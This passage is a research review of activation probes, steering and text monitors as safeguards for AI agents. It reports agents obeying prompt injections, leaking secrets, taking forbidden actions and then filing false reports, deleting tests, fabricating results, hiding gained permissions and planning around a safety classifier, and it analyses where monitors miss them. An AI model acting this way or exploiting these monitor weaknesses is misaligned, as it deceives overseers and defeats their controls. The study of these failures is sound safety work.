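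The main test is more informative because it measures whether the probe can tell if the agent's next step is harmful, with refusals of malicious tasks counted as safe. The probe made four errors on 469 steps from Llama, whose test runs included 16 clear refusals. If it had responded only to malicious requests, it should have misclassified most of those refusals. But the probe predicts only the immediate step, and it did not reliably raise an alarm under prompt injection, where the user's task was harmless and the malicious goal came from a tool result.

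### How much is settled before the agent acts

An early alarm can't predict a choice that the agent hasn't yet made. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much is already settled when an agent first reads a planted instruction. They replayed AgentDojo runs exactly up to that point, then let the agent continue several times from the same state. If p(s) is the probability of obeying from state s, and ȳ the overall rate of obeying, then the share of the variation in outcomes that is fixed at this point is

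V = variance of p(s) across states / [ȳ × (1 − ȳ)]

If agents obey 80% of the time from half of the states and 20% of the time from the other half, then ȳ is 0.5, the variance is 0.09, and V is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. If each state always led to the same outcome, V would be 1.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without writing out its reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. When it reasoned first, more than a third of the variation arose after the agent had read the instruction. This limits every monitor that runs at the time of reading, whether it uses activations or text.

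The choice then formed gradually. In banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what was still undecided, and the first 70% settled 62%. To test whether activations revealed the choice early, Jia and colleagues compared obeying and resisting runs that had started from the same state, so that differences in exposure could not help the probes. In the first 20% of the reasoning, the probes' scores ranged from 0.07 below a text classifier's score to 0.03 above it.

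A different method came close to the best possible forecast. It ran the agent forward several times from its current point in the reasoning, without carrying out the real action. Another model then judged the resulting tool calls. This takes far more compute than a probe but doesn't require access to activations.

These results also affect how researchers should label runs. With reasoning on, two runs of the same task agreed on the outcome in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the setting. A probe that correctly estimates a 50% risk will look wrong half the time if the researcher runs each task once. Sinha's agent always chose its most likely next token, so each case had a single outcome, but many deployed agents don't choose tokens this way.

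### Agents that refuse and then give in

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, comes closest to testing an alarm after a refusal. One agent holds a secret, such as a password, and must never share it. A second agent keeps asking for it as a colleague might, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in. In the development data, Qwen3-32B leaked the secret in 66 of 152 such conversations.

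Raghav read the activations at the end of the prompt before every reply or tool call. To keep exposure constant, Raghav compared each reading only with others from the same scenario and round. The table gives the AUROC for scenarios that were not in the probe's training data.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this agent ever leak the secret? | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Will it leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
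| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will this call leak it? | 0.96 | 0.91 |

While a Qwen agent is still refusing, its activations are almost no help in predicting whether it will eventually give in. This may be partly because the outcome depends on messages the other agent hasn't written yet. The signal becomes strong only after the model has read the message it is about to give in to.

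Even the late signal can mostly be recovered from the text. A word-counting classifier trained on the same examples as the probe scored 0.93 for Qwen and 0.86 for gpt-oss-20b. On a separate set of Qwen conversations, the classifier scored 0.96, the probe scored 0.98, and a text monitor not trained on these examples scored 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over that monitor therefore comes from the training examples.

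The probe may also be detecting any disclosure, whether forbidden or permitted. When an agent had just read the secret from a file, the probe's score crossed the alarm threshold for at least 97% of both permitted and forbidden disclosures. At other times, it crossed the threshold for 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. The permitted disclosures never followed pressure from another agent, so this difference could reflect pressure rather than rule-breaking.

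### False alarms over a long task

With a threshold chosen to flag 5% of calls in harmless conversations, Raghav's probe caught 31 of 38 leaks on new Qwen conversations. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in conversations where the agent never gave in. That sounds tolerable until one counts the calls. If a monitor checks a safe task n times, each time with a false alarm probability of p, and the checks are independent, then

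probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The median conversation without a leak had 23 calls. With p = 0.05, that gives a 69% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms are independent. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms tended to cluster in the same conversations. Stopping the agent at every alarm would therefore interrupt most conversations in which it didn't leak. With a stricter threshold that stopped about one in twenty of these conversations, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaks in time.

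A high AUROC doesn't prevent this problem, because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores. In one of Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether a hijacked agent would carry out the attacker's goal. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, raised them on 18.7% and 20.0% of new cases.

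Gao's results were better in two tests that didn't involve agents, where monitors combining activations and text caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% threshold. Choosing such a threshold with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of safe cases will exceed it takes at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. Repeated checks within one task don't count as independent.

### Unsafe calls that look harmless

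Some unsafe calls are hard to recognise even after the model has written them. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, studied 180 pairs of agent runs that had identical messages and final calls, and differed only in the description of the tool being called. In one pair, the safe description labelled the tool's two inputs "username" and "password", while the unsafe one labelled them only "u" and "p". In the unsafe run, the agent therefore sent a password to a tool whose description didn't indicate which input was meant for it.

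They tested three guard models, which are safety classifiers such as Qwen3Guard. For each pair, they checked whether the unsafe run received the higher score. The guards' own verdict scores did no better than chance. A direction calculated from other pairs and applied to the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. The same method ranked up to 98% correctly when applied to the activations of general-purpose models.

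To check whether the direction responded to any badly described tool, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. The unsafe-looking version scored higher in only 54% of pairs. The models' activations therefore link the flawed description to the tool in use. This does not show that they represent the call as unsafe, because Jiao and Anderson did not compare the edit with a harmless change to the called tool. The benchmark's labels were also assigned without running the altered tools, so they were not confirmed by actual harm.

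On six broader collections of agent runs, a probe trained on examples from all six had an average F1 of 80.7 out of 100, against 62.3 for the best guard. But a model fully fine-tuned on the same examples scored 3.5 points higher than the probe, so the training data again explain much of the gain. More elaborate readouts of the activations matched or slightly exceeded the fine-tuned model. When the researchers left each collection out of training in turn, the best readout's lead over the guards shrank, with a score of 65.7 against their 61.1.

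The method reads the whole run, including the final call, so it doesn't forecast anything. It could still be useful if it ran after the agent wrote a call but before the software executed it. Even when the agent's developer gives no access to its internal state, the method can run the same text through a second model and use that model's activations.

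## Experiments that change the internal state and watch what follows

A probe can predict an unsafe action from a signal that does not help cause it. For example, a planted instruction might raise an internal signal and, through a separate mechanism, make an agent more likely to obey. The signal would then predict obedience, but removing it would not change the agent's behaviour.

Researchers who test for lingering unsafe signals by changing a model's activations also have to check its behavior on later turns, because a single-turn test can't distinguish a prevented failure from a delayed one. If an agent skips a forbidden action on the turn where researchers steer it but takes the action two turns later, a single-turn test will record a success. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that nearly all evaluations of steering use single-turn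 prompts.

### Signals that predict without controlling

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined directions in a model's activations that predict when it will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on the model's behaviour, although even the lower score was clearly better than chance. Only removing a direction with a score of 0.778 had an effect, reducing changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points.

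A failed intervention doesn't prove the signal is irrelevant, because the model may use it in a form that one direction doesn't capture. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took a direction from a probe that detects how errors spread through a model's written reasoning. Across 11,556 generated answers, steering along that direction changed the outcome no more than steering along random directions did. But steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of 57 examples from one group.

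Interventions that seem to succeed should be interpreted with the same caution. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that suppressing the features chosen to control a behaviour can leave that behaviour recoverable. Steering can also lose its effect while it is still being applied, as when Llama-3.3-70B returned to the user's question in experiments by McKenzie and colleagues. They point out that a model might similarly resist steering meant to make it safer.

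### Tasks that differ in one fact

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) report the most detailed follow-up in *The Agent Knew*. They built 24 kinds of task for agents with simulated tools. Each task has two versions that differ in a single fact, which decides whether a critical action is authorised. In one task, the finance department wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000, and stopping one group of servers would be enough. In the forbidden version, the agent looks up these servers and reads that another team has reserved them, so it may not stop them. In the authorised version, it may stop them. Everything else is the same, including the random seed, so any systematic difference between the versions must come from that fact.

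The agents ran on four open models. After reading that an action was forbidden, they took it anyway in 13% of runs with Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), 5% with gpt-oss-20b, 3% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and 2% with Qwen3.8-27B. In one run, Muse noted in its reasoning that it needed permission, but it stopped the servers and then asked for permission as if they were still running. After the owner refused, it wrote in its final report that the bill could not be reduced.

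Asking for permission after a violation was a strong sign that the agent's report was false. Among 1,081 violations by three of the models, 70% of reports were false when the agent had asked for permission afterwards, compared with 8% when it had not.

### A weak early forecast and a strong late one

Fayyazi and colleagues read the activations with a linear probe, which they call a readout. Its weights are

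w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations before violations and before safe behaviour, and Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. The formula starts from the difference of means and gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. For the forecast just before an action, the safe examples included the agent's other actions and the same critical action from the authorised version. A probe that merely recognised the type of action would therefore do badly.

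They compared the readout with two monitors that read text, a word-counting classifier trained on the same tasks and a language model that read the agent's history and written reasoning without such training. The table gives the AUROC within each model and type of task. The language model scored only a sample of the cases, about a third of those in the first row and about 8% of those just before the action.

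| Moment and comparison | Activations | Trained text classifier | Language model as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the fact appears | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | – |
| One action before the violation | 0.756 | 0.778 | – |
| Just before the action, all safe examples | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Just before the action, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
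| Just before the action, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The first row is the closest to a test of disposition. All its agents have read the same kind of prohibition and none has violated it yet, so exposure to the prohibition can't distinguish them. The activations weakly predict which agents will go on to violate it, slightly better than either text monitor does. However, the language-model monitor was at a disadvantage because it ran out of reasoning budget in 48% of cases and had to answer before it finished reasoning.

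By the time the forecast is strong, the agent has already written the reasoning that leads to its next action. Before collecting the data, Fayyazi and colleagues had planned to test whether the readout beats the text monitors at this point, and it did not. The readout scored 0.007 higher than the trained classifier, well within the uncertainty, and 0.022 lower than the language model monitor on the cases both had scored. It was better at separating violations from unrelated actions, but the text monitors were better at the harder task of telling forbidden from authorised versions of the same action, because the permission is written in the context.

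The comparisons for false reports were also mixed. Across all conditions, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.715 and the trained text classifier 0.786. The probe's lead over the untrained language model monitor was too uncertain to pass the planned test. It did pass when the researchers had told the agent to keep permissions out of its reasoning, with 0.809 for the probe and 0.652 for the untrained monitor. The trained text classifier still reached 0.777 in that condition, so the instruction mainly weakened the untrained monitor relative to the probe.

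The readout appears to detect when the agent represents an action as unauthorised. On AgentDojo, it rarely responded when agents obeyed planted instructions signed in the user's name, and the agents' reasoning showed that they treated these instructions as the user's own. Fayyazi and colleagues then refitted the readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks. They labelled a call safe if the agent had read an attack but not obeyed it. This guards against confusing exposure to an attack with commitment to it, a problem Sinha found in other probes. The refitted readout separated calls that obeyed an attack from these safe calls with an AUROC of 0.97 in Gemma 4 and 0.94 in gpt-oss.

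### One steered turn or a check on every action

The researchers used a different vector to change what the agent does. They let an agent continue several times from the same point and separated the continuations that broke the rule from those that didn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Since both groups start from the same context, most of its effect cancels out, and the vector mainly reflects what the agent does next.

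The readout only triggers the steering. If its score for a proposed tool call exceeds a threshold, the agent writes the turn again with the steering vector added. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the signal in the readout causes violations. For false reports, the researchers did steer against a detector's own direction. That direction predicted lies with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88, but steering against it didn't reduce them. A vector built from honest and dishonest continuations, almost exactly perpendicular to the detector's direction, lowered the share of false reports in Muse from 71% to 44%.

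For the follow-up, Fayyazi and colleagues restarted the agent just before violations that had already happened, with and without the intervention, so the violation rates are much higher than in ordinary runs. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, first without the intervention and then with it. In the last column, the follow-up lasted 6 more turns for Gemma 4 and 12 for the other models.

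| Model | At the steered turn | By 6 turns later, after one steered turn | By the end, with every action checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 41% → 5.5% | 65.5% → 57.5% | 68% → 15% |
| Qwen3.8 | 26.6% → 4.3% | 40.2% → 23.4% | 41% → 5% |
| Muse | 17.5% → 9.5% | 40.5% → 34% | 38% → 17% |
| gpt-oss | 68.5% → 51% | 81% → 64% | 77% → 63% |

The first column can be misleading, as the Gemma 4 results show. Steering prevented a violation at that turn in 71 of 200 runs, but about 70% of those 71 runs had one within the next six turns. By then, 115 runs had included a violation, compared with 131 without steering. In Qwen3.8 and Muse, about 60% to 65% of the runs where steering prevented a violation had one later. Checking every action worked much better in all three models, even though two of them had twice as many turns in which to fail.

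In gpt-oss, only 16% of the prevented violations returned, but steering had prevented relatively few. Checking every action lowered the final violation rate by 14 points, which was no improvement on the 17 points after one steered turn. The steering itself seems to be weak in this model, which still broke the rule at the steered turn in 57.5% of runs when the researchers steered it whether or not the readout raised an alarm.

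In the authorised versions, this protection hindered legitimate work. Steering Gemma 4 at the decision regardless of the readout reduced the share of turns with legitimate progress from 89% to 58.5%, while steering only after an alarm reduced it to 81.5%. When the system checked every action, Gemma 4 completed 94% of the authorised tasks instead of 100%, but it completed all of them when the system sent repeated alarms to an approver.

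It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from the change in activations. A random vector of the same size made every turn in Gemma 4 unusable, so that test can't show whether a milder disturbance would also have prevented violations. Regenerating the turn might help by itself. Every test point had led to a violation once, but when Gemma 4 continued from those points without steering, it committed a violation at that turn in only 41% of runs. Regenerating flagged turns with a new random seed and no steering would be a useful control.

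The alarm also doesn't have to come from activations. Steering prevented about as many violations at the decision when the language model triggered it instead, at the same rate of false alarms. The readout's advantage here is speed, because it took less than a tenth of a second, while one call to the language model took about 33 seconds.

Preventing the action also prevented many of the lies about it. In Muse, checking every action reduced the share of runs with a misreported violation from 16.8% to 5.1%. Also steering towards honesty at the final report brought no further improvement, although the same kind of steering had worked on reports that followed a late request for permission.

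### Why a prevented violation comes back

Fayyazi and colleagues write that the intent persists after a steered turn, and they attribute this to the context. When the steering stops, the agent generates its next turn from a conversation in which the user's goal is still unmet and the forbidden action would still achieve it. The activations are then likely to favour the action again, without any separate store of the intention. In Muse, the readout raised an average of 3.8 alarms per run in the forbidden version and 1.0 in the authorised one, so the warning state did tend to recur.

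"Intent" may suggest something more persistent than the data require. In Gemma 4, 70% of the prevented violations came back, but an independent risk of 18% per turn would also give a 70% chance of at least one violation in six turns. The figures imply that 49 of the 118 runs that stayed safe at the test point without steering (42%) also failed later. The rate may be higher after steering because something in these contexts still pushes towards the violation, but the steered runs would otherwise have failed at once, so they were probably riskier from the start.

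In another experiment, the researchers changed the text instead of the activations. They gave open models transcripts in which other agents were about to break an airline's rules. At 99 such points, gpt-oss continued with the forbidden action in 40% of cases, Gemma 4 in 15% and Qwen3.8 in 6%. When the researchers inserted a question about whether the action was allowed, followed by the answer "NOT ALLOWED", the three models together committed one violation. Steering after an alarm had made no difference in this setting, where the agents apparently didn't represent the action as forbidden. In the tasks about servers and permissions, however, the agents had read the prohibition and acted against it, so a written rule isn't always enough.

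An influence can also persist through the model's own earlier text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put parts of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. Deleting a harmful request might therefore leave some of its influence if the reasoning it produced stays in the context.

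They also studied scenarios in which models blackmail someone, removing single sentences from the reasoning before letting the model continue. Similar content often reappeared later, so they repeated the removal until it no longer did. Sentences that set out a plan were hard to eliminate, and eliminating them changed the outcome more than eliminating other kinds did. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, with almost no effect on the outcome. So a model may soon write again what a single correction removed, much as the agents returned to the forbidden action.

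### Corrections that lasted

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brief correction was usually enough to restore safety in six open reasoning models that accept images as well as text. The method, SafeThink, uses a separate safety model to score each reasoning step. When the score is too low, SafeThink rejects the step, adds the words "Wait, think safely" to the reasoning, where they remain, and lets the model generate new candidates for the step. The researchers call this steering, but they changed the text and did not measure or edit activations.

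To find out how long the correction had to continue, they allowed it only in the first m steps. In three combinations of model and test set, the attack success rate fell steeply as m increased and levelled off by m = 3, often by m = 2. With the full method, the rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7% for LlamaV-o1 on one set of jailbreaks and from 69.1% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision on another. R1-Onevision's accuracy on visual maths problems hardly changed.

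An attack counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful, including in its reasoning, so the later steps must also have stayed mostly safe. The choice of words mattered, since "Wait, think again" didn't work, and drawing up to 20 candidates without the added phrase didn't produce steps above the safety threshold either. However, the researchers chose the phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks they tested on, so the method may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar attacks.

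### Timing, surrounding text and length of task

Timing could explain part of the difference between these results. SafeThink intervenes as the model starts to reason, but Fayyazi and colleagues steered agents after their reasoning had already led to a forbidden call. Early changes have had larger effects elsewhere too. When Kwon added a harm signal after a forced opening, it restored some refusals in the first half of the response and very few in the second.

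von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted errors, irrelevant text and other disturbances at five points in the reasoning of nine models. The models usually recovered, but early disturbances harmed the final answer more than late ones. These were maths, science and logic problems that all the models could solve, so recovery had a well-defined target that an agent with conflicting goals may lack.

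Early correction is harder in the agent tasks because, just after the decisive fact appears, the readout barely distinguishes runs that will later end in a violation from those that won't. Steering every run at that point would avoid the need for a forecast, but when the researchers steered every run at the decision, they blocked a lot of authorised work. Early correction is easier with a jailbreak prompt, because the harmful aim is present from the start and a text classifier can often detect it in the first reasoning steps. Late correction can also work if it continues. J-Anchor, for example, kept pushing models away from harm after 500 forced tokens.

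Both methods discard the flagged passage and generate a new one, so replacing unsafe text can't be the whole explanation. The methods differ in what surrounds the new passage. SafeThink leaves an explicit safety cue that all later tokens can attend to, and little unsafe reasoning comes before it. Steering an agent's turn leaves no such cue and keeps all the earlier turns. Macar and colleagues found that sentences the model had generated in context changed its decisions more reliably than handwritten ones. SafeThink combines both kinds, because the model writes its own new step after the fixed phrase.

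Old mistakes in the context can make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports this effect in long chains of simple operations. It also reports that models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only their most recent turns. That remedy suits tasks in which old turns no longer matter, but an agent that loses its early turns may also lose the prohibition. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that letting the models reason before each answer removed the effect. All four of Fayyazi and colleagues' agents reasoned before acting, so this effect probably doesn't explain their violations.

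Task length also matters. A jailbreak test ends soon after the model refuses, but an agent that declines a forbidden call still has a task to complete and may consider the same call on every later turn. SafeThink can also intervene several times within the first few steps, whereas the agent received only one correction, in a single steered turn. SafeThink's corrections might not have lasted as well if the user in the jailbreak tests had asked again.

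To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same agent tasks, steering some runs right after the prohibition appears and others just before the forbidden call. They could add a written reminder to half of each group and follow every run for the same number of turns. If later turns stayed safe only in runs with the reminder, the lasting effect would come from the text. If early steering kept later turns safe without the reminder, the timing of the internal change would matter independently of the text.

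## Reports from deployed frontier models

Fayyazi and colleagues could read their agents' activations because the models were open. The companies that build the strongest models keep the weights private, so outsiders learn about these models' internals mainly from the developers' reports. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran before release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devoted about 30 pages of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview to the model's activations.

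Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of customers. The readings come from several earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the destructive actions seen in those versions are much rarer and milder in the final one.

### Sentences written from a single activation

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and calculated directions for emotions and personality traits. It also used a newer tool, the activation verbalizer, which is an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to take the activation at one token and write a short summary of what that activation represents. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens list single tokens, but a verbalizer can write phrases, such as "cleanup to avoid detection".

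Anthropic warns that these explanations can be false. The verbalizer doesn't trace how the network reached its state, and its explanations may contain made-up details, including things that are not in the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for concepts that the explanations keep mentioning, especially at several tokens, and treats this repetition as solid evidence that the activations represent those concepts.

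Repetition across tokens helps rule out random errors more than systematic ones. A verbalizer is a language model with its own tendencies. If it tended to describe any dramatic conversation as a safety test, it would do so at many tokens. Nearby tokens also share context, so five matching explanations are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

The word lists of the Jacobian lens also have problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions averaged into the lens are so noisy that they corrupt the result. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. The counts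 of dangerous words in the Qwen1.5 copies varied a lot with the choice of readout, so they might change again with the J++ lens.

### Active features behind harmless explanations

One case in the Mythos Preview card resembles a correction in a chat. A safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting that the model had put into a script. The model wrote that the block was right, but a feature for policy violations was active during both the first attempt and this acknowledgement. The model then planned another way to get the same result and wrote the plan into a comment. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the comment, which mentioned none of these.

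The verbalizer's explanations at the time of the block described the task as legitimate and the new plan as the right decision. Anthropic concludes that the model represented the plan as a way around a check, but not as wrong. The classifier blocked the second attempt as well, and the model then wrote a clean script. Anthropic doesn't report how active the features were while the model wrote that script, which would have been the most useful measurement. If the policy-violation feature was as active then as it was before the second attempt, its activity would not distinguish a real correction from another violation.

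Two other cases involve concealment. In one, the model gained permissions it was not supposed to have and then removed the traces. It gave a plausible technical reason for the removal in a code comment, while features for strategic manipulation and concealed actions were active. In the other, the model had instructions not to read certain records, but its search was too broad and accidentally returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active, and the model submitted the answer without saying where it came from.

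The low reading during the accidental search makes the second case more convincing, because it provides a comparison within the same transcript. But the model had also written in its reasoning that its stated uncertainty should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a monitor could have caught the concealment by reading that text, without using activations.

The tools sometimes give different results. In another episode, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify the tests, and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no corresponding sparse autoencoder feature. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn such a feature. However, the model's instructions had mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so some of these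 explanations may reflect that text. Anthropic didn't test whether the model's representation of a grader influenced its behavior.

### A feature that can promote or prevent an action

Anthropic did test the influence of some other features. In one transcript, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for login credentials it had no authority to use. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Strongly amplifying it did too, but because the model described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted action more likely, while stronger amplification led to refusal.

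According to Anthropic, such features carry both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it; weak activity makes the action more prominent, while strong activity triggers a refusal. This complicates the simplest test of a leftover signal, which is to reduce it and see whether the model complies more or less often. In the credentials case, both reducing and increasing the signal made the model safer, so changing it in only one direction would not have revealed what it was doing.

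The readings that best separated destructive actions from harmless ones were for emotions and character traits, which have little to do with danger. Anthropic compared the turns just before a destructive action with the turns before the model paused to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. Directions for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, and those for negative emotions and for careful, rigorous characters were less active. When Anthropic steered the model by adding a "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction, it deliberated less and acted destructively more often. Adding directions for frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. The activation differences are between averages, so they don't show how well the readings would sort individual cases.

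### How transcripts reached the card

To monitor training, Anthropic identified features for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). It flagged a sampled transcript if any feature's highest activity in it was in the top 1% of a reference set. Using the features directly as a training signal could have taught the model to evade them, and Anthropic never did this.

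False alarms add up across features, as they do across repeated checks in a long agent task. With 20 independent features, for example, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

The next steps removed most of these alarms. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic discarded groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the monitored model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. Anthropic then searched the remaining groups for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst of them.

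Selecting transcripts in which a strong signal and notable behaviour occur together is a sensible way to find problems, but it can't show how often the same signal occurs when nothing goes wrong. In one published example, a bug left the model without a tool it needed. A feature for guilt and shame was active even though the model found another valid solution.

Most of these readings also come from actions in progress, not from safe text after a refusal or correction. The card doesn't report how often a failure followed a high reading.

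### Unspoken signs of being tested

The card does give rates for another measurement, whether the model represents its situation as a test. Anthropic measured this in automated audits, in which another model simulates users and sets up tempting or harmful situations. It first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. A separate grader checked the model's own text for signs of a test.

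| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Audit turns with no sign of a test | 83.0% |
| Audit turns with ambiguous signs | 9.4% |
| Audit turns with signs, in text or activations | 7.6% |
| Separate audit conversations with no unspoken signs | 71.3% |
| Turns in internal coding sessions with unspoken signs | about 0.3% |

In most of the 7.6% of turns that contained a sign, the model's text didn't mention a test. The fourth row implies that 28.7% of conversations contained at least one unspoken sign. This is roughly what one would expect from the per-turn rate, since about 27% of four-turn conversations would contain a sign if each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of one.

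The last row, based on about 2,700 turns, suggests that the verbalizer doesn't flag tests indiscriminately. But ordinary coding is a low-stakes comparison, and Anthropic notes that false positives might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A second method, a probe built from prompts with and without test wording, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Both methods flagged all four examples in the card.

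In one of those examples, the model was playing a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace. It declined to buy highly enriched uranium and, when the user insisted, declined to draft a message to the seller. Its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer's explanations described a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. An internal reading that accompanies a refusal therefore may not concern harm. It would still matter if the refusal depended on the model suspecting a test, because the model might then refuse less often in ordinary use.

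Anthropic tested this dependence by weakening three directions in an early version of the model: one for being tested, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. As a control, it used directions from harmless contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly as cooperation with human misuse, but stayed below that of two older, unsteered Claude models. Deception hardly changed. Some, but not most, of the model's good behaviour in audits therefore seems to depend on representing them as audits.

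### Later system cards

In June 2026, Anthropic reported similar findings for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and its activations indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while it carried them out. Its text again did not always show when the model represented a situation as a test.

Anthropic used a different method in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In the training review for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had used internal features to select transcripts. This time it started with transcripts that its monitoring of behaviour had already flagged as concerning. A Claude model then investigated each one with a natural language autoencoder, which, like the verbalizer, turns the activation at one token into a written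 explanation. It looked for explanations that differed from what the model under review had written or went beyond it. Most of the transcripts, and all of the activations, came from an early version of the model under review.

The card lists ten patterns without saying how common they are. In one example, a model with no tool for running code rewrote the computer opponent of a browser game and reported that one version had won decisively "in my runs". Explanations of the model's internal state at those words indicated that the model had never run the game and was inventing the result. Anyone who knew which tools the model had could have spotted the false claim in the text. The explanations add some evidence that the claim was not just a slip.

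In another possible pattern, a model takes a consequential action that the user never requested, while its activations represent the user as having approved it. An alarm that responds when activations represent a violation would probably miss this, just as the readout of Fayyazi and colleagues rarely responded when agents mistook planted instructions for the user's own.

In a third pattern, the model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the explanations suggest that it had settled on the action before it began reasoning. Researchers could check this with Jia and colleagues' method. If the choice was already made, nearly all continuations from the start of the reasoning should end in the same action. Anthropic found the ten patterns consistent with earlier models and saw no sign of significant misalignment in them.

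Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both models on November 9. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings make activations more important, although the second is about monitors that read text.

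OpenAI's work on the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is a closer counterpart to Anthropic's readings, although the researchers had deliberately fine-tuned the misaligned models they studied. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving from trying to reverse-engineer networks towards solving practical safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

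### How much weight the readings can bear

Internal readings have played a small part in Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models", based mostly on training monitoring, behavioural tests and security measures. It mentions white-box work, which reads a model's internals, as further reassurance about recent models, but describes the amount as limited.

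By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It cited what models had done in cybersecurity tests, not readings of their activations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates one such incident, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a test by the UK AI Security Institute in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may represent situations as tests more often than Anthropic believes.

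METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of that report on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

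The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. Their verdict covers all of Anthropic's methods, so it does not measure how well verbalizers or features work. But if the methods might miss a higher risk, the absence of alarming results is weak evidence of safety.

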